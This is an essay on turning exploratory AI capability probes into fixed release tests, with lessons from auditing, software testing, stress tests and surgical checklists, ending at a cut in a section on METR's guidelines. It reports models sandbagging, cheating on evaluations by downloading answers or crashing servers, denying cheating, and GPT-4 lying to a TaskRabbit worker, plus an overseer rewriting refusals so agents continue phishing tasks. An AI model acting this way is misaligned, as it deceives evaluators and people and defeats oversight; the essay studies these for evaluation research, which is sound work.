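# From Exploratory Capability Probes to Routine Release Tests: What Is Lost

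## What a capability test can show, and what a failed one cannot

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, rather than what it tends to do. Developers of the most advanced models run these tests before a release, mainly to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, or could cause serious harm on its own. Some tests are exploratory probes, in which researchers spend days or weeks with one model and change the task, the tools and the prompts as they learn. Others are fixed suites that run overnight on each new model. Software grades the answers, and the scores help developers decide whether to release the model or require safeguards first. A test used in this decision is called a release gate.

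Developers have turned many of their exploratory probes into tests that a model must pass before release. This routinisation replaces an expert inquiry with a repeatable procedure that has set steps and outputs, which makes testing faster and cheaper. Whether it also lets dangerous abilities go undetected depends on how much a test result can prove.

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave an agent (a model that uses tools and works in steps) a single harmless job: build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to approve it, and the run cost about $1,000. The team checked on the agent daily and stepped in five times. Four of those interventions were unrelated to the agent's ability, since Apple requires a human at certain points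 and a background program once crashed. NIST, the US standards agency, describes AI evaluations as sets of tasks that correspond to real-world problems, with automatic grading. In such an evaluation, any of the four stoppages could have been graded as a failure of the model.

### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

Testers cannot try most dangerous activities for real, so they use proxy tasks, which are easier to run and score. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the method. Evaluators identify the routes by which a model could cause harm, design a proxy task for each route, and try to get the model to do it. If the model succeeds, some action follows, such as holding back the release. Developers' policies often tie this action to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards.

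Bringing out a model's full ability takes more than asking it to do a task, and this work is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual methods: better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps. AISI compares the possible gain to that from using five to twenty times more computing power in training. It also calls elicitation "part science, part craft", which matters for anyone who hopes to automate it.

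A genuine success shows that the model can do at least the task tested. A failure shows only that this model did not do the task with this scaffold, these prompts and this budget. In the companion paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation has reached a model's limit.

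Developers nevertheless rely on rule-out tests, in which a model's failure counts as evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that developers were relying primarily on arguments from inability to show that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which made an early case for testing models for dangerous abilities, listed overtrust in evaluations as one of the hazards of such testing.

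On Barnett and Thiergart's account, the step from "it failed" to "it cannot" needs these assumptions:

1. The evaluators have considered every route to harm that an attacker, or the model itself, could find.
2. Success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous one, so that no other path leads around it.
3. The evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability for the threat in question.

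For misuse by people, a developer could perhaps justify all of these assumptions. Evaluators can bring in domain experts and give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as further training on the task or a helpful-only model (a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests). They lose those advantages if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or if the developer publishes them. For a model that acts on its own, Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify the assumptions, since it might take routes no human would think of. That is a demanding standard, and the assumptions can be more or less well supported. A failure after months of skilled effort is better evidence than a failure after one night, and a developer who has to show only that disaster is improbable can rely on assumptions that are probably true.

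Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds of elicitation by what the tester is trying to put a ceiling on. Human-bounding elicitation concerns what a human adversary could extract from the model. It relies on comparing labour and skill, so if a hundred full-time contractors cannot get the model to do the task, a lone terrorist probably cannot either. The argument has to be made again as public scaffolds and training methods improve, which a developer can do while the model stays on its own servers. Generalisation-bounding elicitation concerns what the inputs of real deployment might unlock in the model, and having more people attempt the task helps little with this. A model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform in the test. Training a helpful-only version would remove a general aversion to harmful tasks, but it might miss sandbagging that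 the model confined to a few important tests. The paper expresses doubt that models of the time could do this reliably. AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when told to.

### One model, two verdicts

How much a failure proves also depends on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a proxy task in 5% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 0.95ᵏ chance of failing all k attempts and a 1 − 0.95ᵏ chance of succeeding at least once. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the general formula for at least one success as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate on one attempt.

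| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Against a gate at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | below |
| 4 | 19% | below |
| 5 | 23% | above |
| 10 | 40% | above |
| 50 | 92% | above |

Suppose a policy calls for stronger safeguards at a 20% success rate. A release test that scores single attempts would clear this model, while one that allows ten would stop it. Both calculations are correct, and the appropriate test depends on which user the threshold concerns. Someone attacking a computer can often retry easily and sees at once whether the attack worked, so the success rate over fifty attempts is relevant. Someone following a laboratory protocol may have no way to pick the one good answer out of fifty, so the single-attempt rate of 5% is closer to what that person could achieve.

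The same calculation shows that a short run of failures proves little. Ten attempts with this model produce no successes about 60% of the time. The measured success rate is then zero and, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, so is the usual estimate of its margin of error, even though the true success rate is above zero. A tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The calculation holds only if, given the task and a fixed set-up, no attempt influences another and each has the same chance of success. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states these conditions for its own repeated-attempt figures. Retries within one run break them because the model can see what it tried before. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and on three of five benchmarks most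 unsolved runs ended because the model had begun to repeat itself. Dependence between attempts can also help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, retries added 25 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9 when it did not.

An average score on one attempt can also mislead, because it doesn't show how much the model would gain from more attempts. If a model always solves one task in a suite of twenty and never solves the rest, it scores 5% on one attempt and 5% on fifty. An average of 5% on one attempt is compatible with anything from 5% to 40% after ten, depending on how the successes are spread over the tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that in real data, the chance of continued failure on any one problem shrinks exponentially, but the average over problems improves more slowly because each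 attempt at some problems has only a tiny chance of success. *CUA-SWE* (2026) gives a small recent example. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks at the first attempt and 18 within three. If every task had had the same success rate, three attempts should have solved about 22.

### What a gate can lose

Fidelity is how closely a test matches the real activity and the real model. A multiple-choice test on virology is quick to run. An uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, takes far longer but is much closer to the misuse that worries developers. Outside testers often work on a snapshot, a copy of the model saved at one point in training. McFadyen and colleagues report that AISI tested two snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.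 Conclusions based on the older snapshot would have been out of date within weeks or months.

The second possible loss is elicitation effort, the work testers put into bringing out a model's ability. Too little effort leaves an elicitation gap, the difference between the ability a test measured and the ability that more elicitation would have shown. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of one part of elicitation, the limit on how many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) a run may use. For about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks, models succeeded only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models complete four times in five from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. If scores are still rising at the token limit, the result is a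 lower bound on the model's ability.

However, a larger budget does not always raise scores much. McFadyen and colleagues found that a much larger budget added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model gained almost nothing from many more tokens on a set of hacking challenges. Some low scores simply reflect low ability, at least with the scaffold in use. But newer models tend to gain more from large budgets, so a gate with a limit that was adequate for last year's model may underestimate this year's.

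Adversarial creativity means inventing attacks that nobody wrote into the test. Red teaming provides it by having people act as adversaries and choose their own lines of attack. A bigger token budget cannot replace it, because a fixed suite contains only the routes its designers thought of. AISI's testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. That record concerns safeguards against misuse, so it is indirect evidence about capability tests, but it does suggest that people who are free to improvise usually find something.

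### Scores that run too high

Tests can also overstate a model's ability. The model may have seen the answers in training. Kapoor and colleagues add that any task precise enough to grade automatically is precise enough to train for, so scores can rise without a matching improvement in general ability. A proxy can also be too easy, as when a model answers textbook questions about a procedure that it could not help anyone carry out.

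A model can also pass a capability test by cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of cheating: solution contamination, in which a model gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the scoring. CAISI caught OpenAI's GPT-5 downloading a published write-up of a hacking challenge and submitting its answer. Such cases made up at least 0.3% of the logs on that test. On an internal test in which models had to exploit known software flaws, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs, simply crashing the server. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 runs across 15 benchmarks and found evidence of leaks and score-gaming in 67% of the runs on one set of science tasks.

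Cheating can make a capability measurement unreliable. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Counting cheating as failure is not necessarily cautious, because it may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly.

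AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked for cheating sometimes attempted it, and that models often failed to admit it when asked. An overnight run cannot reliably guard against such cheating unless someone reads the transcripts. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result.

### What routine tests are for

A fixed test can go wrong in many ways, but it makes scores comparable across models. Developers report on a model's abilities, risks and tests in a system card, where a score means little unless the previous model faced the same tasks under the same limits. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, argues that it is unfair to compare one model's best result out of many attempts with another's single attempt. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI has capped runs on its hacking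 suite at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, while acknowledging that the cap lowers scores. Even with the cap, AISI found that the newest models succeeded nearly every time on the suite's longest tasks. This is called saturation, when scores are so high that a test can no longer distinguish between models, and the only way to avoid it is to replace the test.

Speed and coverage matter as much. In one of the open-ended projects in Kapoor and colleagues' survey, Claude agents built a C compiler at a cost of about $20,000. Nobody will repeat work on that scale for every dangerous ability and every release, but a test suite can be run for every ability on every release, including minor updates that no researcher would spend a week studying.

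Fixed tests also leave less room for discretion. Kapoor and colleagues had to decide whether the crashed background program counted against their agent, and they flag this as a judgement call. In a release decision, the people making such calls may work for a company that wants to ship. Setting the task list, budget and pass mark in advance removes some of those choices and gives outsiders something definite to argue about. Barnett and Thiergart have doubts about evaluations, but they count it as an advantage that evaluations can serve as coordination points for decisions about regulation.

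Elicitation can be partly routine. AISI spent two months standardising its elicitation experiments, with a checklist that covers baselines, pilot studies and fixing obvious failures. It treats the more intuitive and creative parts as evolving norms, which a working group keeps under review.

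## How routine checking fared in financial auditing and software testing

Auditors, software testers and surgeons turned parts of their work into set procedures long before AI developers did. Researchers have tested several of those procedures in experiments, often with working professionals, and the results vary considerably by field.

### Checking the organisation's own checks

A financial audit is an independent accountant's check of a company's accounts. In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments extended the idea to hospitals, schools, universities and much else. In *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. He argued that these demands poorly matched what audits could do.

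He argues that an auditor cannot easily check whether a school teaches well, so the school has to produce something an auditor can check, such as written procedures, targets and records of who followed them. According to LSE's summary of the research, organisations adopted quantitative measures of performance to make themselves auditable, and auditing caused changes that nobody had intended. Auditing can spread this way whether or not it improves teaching, because a school that has built up the records is ready for the next audit.

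What is checked also changes. A large organisation does far too much for an outsider to inspect, so auditors examine its internal control system, which is how the organisation checks itself. Power called this the control of control. In a food factory, for example, an auditor might confirm that someone signs the temperature log every morning but never open a refrigerator. This is often sensible, because an auditor with three weeks will learn more about ten million payments by examining the system that approves them than by reading a few hundred. But the log is evidence about the food only if the people who sign it check the thermometer.

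Power described two ways this can go wrong. In what he called decoupling, an organisation keeps its audit paperwork apart from its real work, so the audit affects nothing. In colonisation, the audit takes over the work, and staff do whatever the auditors measure. Outsiders struggle to tell a good audit from an empty one, because both end in the same clean report. When a company collapses shortly after a clean report, people usually demand more auditing.

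The weakness of this argument is that Power did not measure how common the problem is. He explained how audits can become empty, mostly with British examples, but not how often they do, or how the same hospitals and schools would have fared without audits. An audit that catches a third of the problems may still be worth its cost. Power's later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), still held that keeping an audit trail makes people inclined to go on producing auditable accounts, which helps explain why auditing persists and grows. But he added that auditing does not inherently subvert value and may enhance it. If so, experiments are needed to determine whether a particular routine check does harm.

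### Fraud checklists

Large frauds are rare, so an auditor can work for years without seeing one. Accounting firms therefore gave their staff lists of warning signs, or red flags, such as a domineering chief executive or bonuses that depend on the share price. In 1989 Karen Pincus published an experiment on one such questionnaire in the journal *Accounting, Organizations and Society*. Practising auditors assessed a company with or without a serious fraud in its accounts, some using the questionnaire and some not. Those who used it considered a wider and more uniform set of warning signs. They did about as well as the other auditors when there was no fraud, but worse when there was one, because they rated the risk lower.

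Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, tested two standard tools on 69 auditors, using a fraud case from US Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement. Some auditors had a risk checklist arranged under the headings of SAS No. 82, the 1997 American fraud standard, and others had none. Some had a standard audit programme, which is a ready-made list of procedures, while others planned from scratch. Asare and Wright compared the resulting plans with a benchmark validated by a panel of experts.

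Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than auditors without it. Since the case involved fraud, Asare and Wright took the lower ratings as a sign of worse diagnosis. Auditors with the standard programme planned less effective procedures for detecting the fraud and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. A higher risk rating did not lead to better procedures, but it did make auditors more willing to consult a specialist, so a checklist that lowers the rating may also make them less willing to do so.

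A single fraud case cannot show that a checklist makes auditors worse at telling fraud from honesty, because a checklist that lowered every fraud-risk rating by the same amount would produce the same result. It would also prevent some false alarms at honest companies. Pincus's experiment partly answers this objection, since her questionnaire made little difference in the case without fraud. Both experiments are old, though, and they measured how auditors judged a case on paper, not what they would find in a company's books.

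The best-supported explanation for these results is dilution, in which people give telling facts less weight when they also receive irrelevant ones. Suppose an auditor scores each of ten items on a list from 0 to 10 for how worrying it is. Two items score 9 and the other eight score 2. The average is 3.4, which suggests a mildly risky client, whereas an auditor without the list might have thought mostly about the two alarming facts. Wood tested this with senior auditors in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*. Irrelevant information led auditors with a decision aid to lower their fraud ratings more than those without one, even when the case pointed to a high risk of fraud.

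Another explanation is that people stop searching when the list ends, because an auditor who has ticked every box feels finished and has a document to show for it. There is less evidence for this. In Asare and Wright's experiment, the auditors with a standard programme did plan weaker procedures, which fits this explanation, but they may have trusted that whoever wrote the programme knew better.

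Some aids do help. In 1997 Martha Eining, Donald Jones and James Loebbecke compared auditors who had a checklist, a statistical model, an expert system or no aid. The expert system, a program that led users through the reasoning, made auditors better at distinguishing levels of fraud risk. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a University of Georgia thesis, found that auditors identified more of the relevant risks when their instructions prompted them to link the red flags to what the managers were trying to achieve. This much simpler aid is a routine step that any firm could add to a form. Unlike a list of warning signs, it makes the auditor think about an opponent with a purpose.

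### Making audits unpredictable

Unlike honest error, fraud is deliberately hidden. ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, therefore requires auditors to include an element of unpredictability when they choose the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. The standard's explanatory notes say that employees who know the usual procedures may be better able to conceal false reporting. The notes suggest testing accounts that would normally be too small or too low-risk to examine, changing the timing of tests, sampling differently, or visiting locations unannounced.

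If an auditor examines every invoice above £10,000 and none below it, an employee who knows the rule can submit forty fake invoices for £9,900 each with no risk. Now suppose the auditor also examines a random 5% of the smaller invoices and recognises any fake in the sample. The chance that all forty escape is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the auditor catches at least one about 87% of the time. The extra work is modest, and most of the benefit comes from the employee not knowing which invoices the auditor will pick.

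Familiar checks may also lose some of their value in practice. North Carolina State University's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* reports that the benchmarks auditors most commonly use to judge fraud risk were less effective at identifying fraud than the less common ones. Managers may have learned to keep the familiar figures in order, or auditors may favour benchmarks that are easy to calculate but were never very good.

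The rule on unpredictability is itself an item in a standard, and a firm could satisfy it by visiting one extra warehouse each year and recording the visit in the file. Power's account suggests that some firms would do this. The standard can require auditors to vary their work, but it has to let them choose how.

### Who pays the auditor

An audit can also fail because the auditor doesn't want to find problems, which has little to do with checklists. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a 2013 study by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues based on an experiment there, found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when true emissions were typically higher. The auditors reported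 that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did.

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so that a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a step known as a back-check.
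- In the second year, they also paid auditors partly for accuracy.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

Auditors in both groups took the same kinds of readings from the same kinds of chimneys, and the firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. The measuring procedure and the auditors' skill therefore cannot explain the difference, which leaves the incentives. Because the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Auditors who received a fixed fee but did not expect a back-check might have kept inventing numbers to avoid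 the work of measuring.

The result complicates Power's argument. Gujarat's old system looks like a ritual, with visits, forms and reports that bore little relation to actual air pollution. Yet regulators could fix it without abandoning routine auditing or making it more creative, by using auditors who did not depend on the plants and comparing their readings with a second measurement. Conflicts of interest can't explain the fraud-checklist experiments, however, because those auditors assessed a case on paper and had no client to please, so procedure, like incentives, can spoil a check on its own.

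Back-checks worked in Gujarat partly because a chimney has a true emission level that a second team can measure. A search for unknown problems offers no such comparison. If one auditor misses a well-hidden fraud, a colleague who repeats the same steps will probably miss it too.

### Scripts and exploration in software testing

Software testers have argued for decades over how much to plan in advance. In scripted testing, also called test-case-based testing, a tester follows written cases that give inputs, steps and expected output. In exploratory testing, the tester designs each test while using the program and decides what to try next based on what has just happened. Several controlled experiments have compared these two approaches, which differ much as a fixed suite differs from an exploratory probe.

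Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2007) had 79 advanced software engineering students test an open-source text editor that contained real and planted defects. Each student completed two 90-minute sessions, one using scripted testing and the other exploratory testing. The two approaches did not differ significantly in the number of defects detected, or in the type, severity or difficulty of those defects, but scripted testing produced significantly more reports of defects that did not exist. Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the comparison with 51 students and obtained much the same results.

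Wasif Afzal and colleagues reached a different answer in 2015, in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*. Across four experiments, 24 practitioners and 46 students tested software for 90 minutes using either exploratory or scripted testing. Exploratory testers found an average of about eight defects each, and scripted testers about two. The exploratory testers also found more defects at different levels of difficulty and severity. The number of false reports did not differ significantly between the two groups.

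| Experiment | Testers | When they wrote the test cases | Defects found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itkonen and colleagues | 79 students | before the session | no significant difference | more with scripts |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä | 51 students | before the session | no significant difference | more with scripts |
| Afzal and colleagues | 46 students, 24 practitioners | during the session | more with exploration | no significant difference |

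Much of the disagreement comes from what the experiments counted as testing time. In the 2007 experiment, the students had written their test cases beforehand, and the 90 minutes covered only running them. In the experiments by Afzal and colleagues, scripted testers had to write and run their cases within the same 90 minutes, which left them far less time to find defects. The two approaches find about as many defects when preparation time is not counted, but exploratory testing finds far more when it is. This is not a dispute between rival camps, since Juha Itkonen co-wrote all three papers.

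Which comparison is fairer depends on how often a team will reuse the scripts. Suppose writing a set of cases takes ten hours and running it takes one. A team that runs the set once spends eleven hours on one test. If the team runs it after each of fifty updates, the writing adds only twelve minutes to each run. None of the experiments measured this benefit, because they tested each program once. Reusable scripts are mainly useful for showing that an update has not broken something that used to work, and a session spent looking for new defects does not measure that.

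Some practitioners reject the comparison. DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency* argues that the 2007 experiment has serious problems, and objects that writers on the subject commonly treat exploratory testing as a technique. Its advocates regard it as a broader approach in which a tester can use any technique, including a script. The objection has some force, since students in a 90-minute session can hardly show what an experienced tester does over weeks with a product. But it also makes the claim for exploration harder to test, because a critic of almost any disappointing experiment could say that the participants weren't really exploring.

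Exploratory testing also has drawbacks. Itkonen and Mäntylä reported that exploratory testers had trouble recording what they had done and found. They also accepted that scripted testing has advantages for managing and controlling work in large organisations. With a script, a manager can see more clearly which functions have been covered and by whom.

### Bank stress tests

A bank stress test calculates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. In the United States, the Federal Reserve designs the scenario, and the results help determine how much capital each large bank must hold to absorb losses and how much it can pay shareholders. The first such test, in 2009, covered the 19 largest American bank holding companies. Publishing the results helped calm markets during the financial crisis because it gave investors new information.

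Within a few years, the results of the Federal Reserve's stress tests had become easy to guess. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) found that the losses projected in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both years. It also compared the two recessions in the 2014 test, one of which was meant to be more severe than the other. Although the Fed specified each with 28 economic variables over nine quarters, enough for them to hurt different banks in different ways, the harsher recession was in effect the milder one scaled up. For the average bank, loss rates in the milder recession accounted for 96% of the variation in loss rates across loan types in the harsher one. Bank of America's projected loss rates were a little more than 25% higher in the harsher recession in every category.

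Investors seem to have learned little from the results. Glasserman and Tangirala found no significant correlation between the severity of a bank's reported losses and the movement of its share price when the Fed announced them.

Predictable results can still be correct. Glasserman and Tangirala point out that projected losses should be similar from one year to the next if a bank holds similar loans and the Fed uses similar scenarios. They worry that real financial shocks do not become more predictable in the same way. Some of the stability also comes from banks adapting to the test, since they have a reason to avoid investments that it penalises and to align their own risk estimates with the Fed's. Glasserman and Tangirala suggest using more scenarios and making them more varied.

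The Fed has since moved towards telling banks more in advance. In October 2025 its board proposed publishing the models behind the test and inviting comments on them. Governor Stephen Miran supported the proposal because, he wrote, the test had been obscure since it began and had not yet faced the rigorous testing that disclosure would bring (Miran, 2025). He expected publication to improve the rules over time, make requirements more predictable for banks and make the Fed more accountable.

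His colleague Michael Barr voted against it, warning in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) of an "ossified exercise" that would give false comfort. Banks could study the published models and buy risky assets whose dangers the models underestimate. They could also take out temporary hedges (trades that offset losses), even if they could not keep them in place during a real crisis. When commenting on the models, banks would object to whatever raised their requirements and stay quiet about errors in their favour, so corrections would tend to lower their requirements. He also expected banks to hold less spare capital and put less effort into assessing their own risks once the test became more routine. If every bank then relied on the same models to manage its business, all of them could overlook the same danger.

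Barr also objected to changes in the models themselves. He calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have projected capital ratios about one percentage point higher in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion of capital. This issue is separate from publication, since the Fed could have made its models more lenient in secret.

The Fed's board adopted final rules on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr voting against. The Fed will seek comments on its scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years. Bao Yilong, writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that the averaging will begin in 2028, and that the Fed expects year-to-year swings in capital requirements to fall by about half without a material change in their overall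 level. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, argued that the stress tests are becoming increasingly hollow, and that the Fed should stop using them to set capital requirements and instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

Miran and Barr could both be right. Outside scrutiny may make the models more accurate for the loans that banks hold today, while publication encourages banks to move into loans for which the models are inaccurate. The main uncertainty is how large that second effect will be. According to Barr, the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate the effect on capital. The Fed chose to take comments on both the models and the scenarios. It could have published the models and kept each year's scenarios secret, which would have allowed outsiders to correct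 errors without showing banks the exact recession to prepare for.

### Surgical checklists

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, giving antibiotics in time, and counting sponges and instruments so that none is left inside the patient.

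In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11% to 7%. The share of patients whose teams carried out all six basic safety steps that the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. The teams already knew about those steps, but the checklist reminded them and probably made it easier for a nurse to stop a surgeon who had skipped one.

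The Canadian province of Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists, and almost all adopted one. David Urbach and colleagues (2014), in the same journal, studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals in the months before and after adoption. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, the results were compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with a fall close to the near-halving reported in 2009.

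Ontario's hospitals already had a death rate about half that of the 2009 group, so they had less room to improve. How hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered more. Those in the earlier study had volunteered and had local teams who trained staff and adapted the list, whereas many in Ontario were responding to a mandate. Ontario hospitals reported very high compliance, but the figures were self-reported. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial alongside the Ontario study that staff had probably not actually used the checklist. If so, Ontario was a case of Power's decoupling, in which staff complete the form without changing how they work.

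This kind of explanation is convenient for supporters of checklists, because it lets them blame any failure on poor use. The 2009 study also had no comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals could have produced some of the gain. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design, introducing the checklist into surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist can evidently help a great deal when teams use it seriously, but much less when an authority simply requires them to have one.

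### Omission and search

A surgical checklist works because the team already knows what to do, and a list is an easy way to keep tired or hurried people from leaving out a step. Auditors looking for fraud and testers looking for new defects don't know in advance where the problem will be. Whoever writes their checklist has to guess, and completing it reveals little about anything the list doesn't cover. This is true even in software testing, where nobody is hiding the defects. In the experiments, scripted testing never found significantly more defects than free exploration, even when the effort of preparing the scripts wasn't counted.

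Capability evaluation involves both avoiding omissions and searching for unknown risks. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, an omission that a checklist could have prevented. Finding a route to harm that no one has written into a test requires a search, and auditors' experience suggests that a longer checklist could make that search harder by surrounding the one alarming result with many reassuring ones.

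## METR's elicitation procedure and the experiments that test elicitation

METR, the independent evaluator that struggled to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, started with hands-on tests in 2023 and published an elicitation procedure a year later. The procedure keeps much of what the testers had been doing by hand, and researchers have since run experiments to measure how well some of its methods work.

### Hands-on tests in 2023

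Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), test early versions. The team, which later became METR, wanted to know whether the model could replicate autonomously, that is, earn money, rent servers and set up copies of itself without human help. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the limits on ARC's access. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). It also had only earlier versions, which were held back by weaknesses in problem-solving and in how much text they could take in at once. The version OpenAI was about to release improved on both. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of replicating, but added that a reliable judgment would require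 ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. OpenAI released the model before ARC had done either.

The best-known episode from these tests involved TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 messaged a worker there for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit login and explicitly suggested hiring a worker. The exchange shows that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie, but not that it could have devised the plan itself. People who retell the results of exploratory tests without mentioning such help can overstate a model's ability.

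*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account of the team's methods. The team built four agents: two from the released GPT-4, one from an early version of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude. Each agent tried each of 12 tasks once, for 48 runs in all. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to trick a real student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a university login.

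A human overseer watched the agents work and sometimes stepped in. If an agent sent a phishing email, the overseer redirected the email and played the student. If the browsing tool malfunctioned, the overseer corrected the error. When a model refused, the overseer changed its words, so that "I cannot complete this task" became "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the model usually carried on. One phishing run needed ten of these changes, about 6% of the agent's actions. Without an overseer, that run would have counted as a failure at the first refusal. But software could probably have made the changes, because they followed a formula and never gave the agent information about the task.

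The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed another 3. All nine successes were on simple tasks, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia or making a phone call through an online service. The phishing run is an example of how the harder tasks went wrong. The agent researched a different person with the same name, used those details to personalise an email, and built an unconvincing fake login page. It then tried to sign up with a web-hosting company and got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page.

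Kinniment and colleagues reasoned that a model able to replicate in the real world could do most or all of the 12 tasks, so agents that failed most of them must be far from that ability. From this rule-out test, they concluded that casual users who could not fine-tune these versions of GPT-4 or Claude were highly unlikely to get them close to replicating. But they did not think the tests gave good assurance about the next generation of models, or about the same models after further training.

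METR had one piece of evidence that training could matter. The released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the early version, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be helpful and harmless, not to replicate itself. But the agent built on the early version also had a shorter context, so training may not explain the whole difference.

### The 2024 guidelines

In March 2024 METR published example guidelines for getting the best performance out of a model on a set of tasks. The goal was to estimate what someone could get from the model with a moderate amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all of that work first. METR gave three reasons for not testing a model exactly as it comes:

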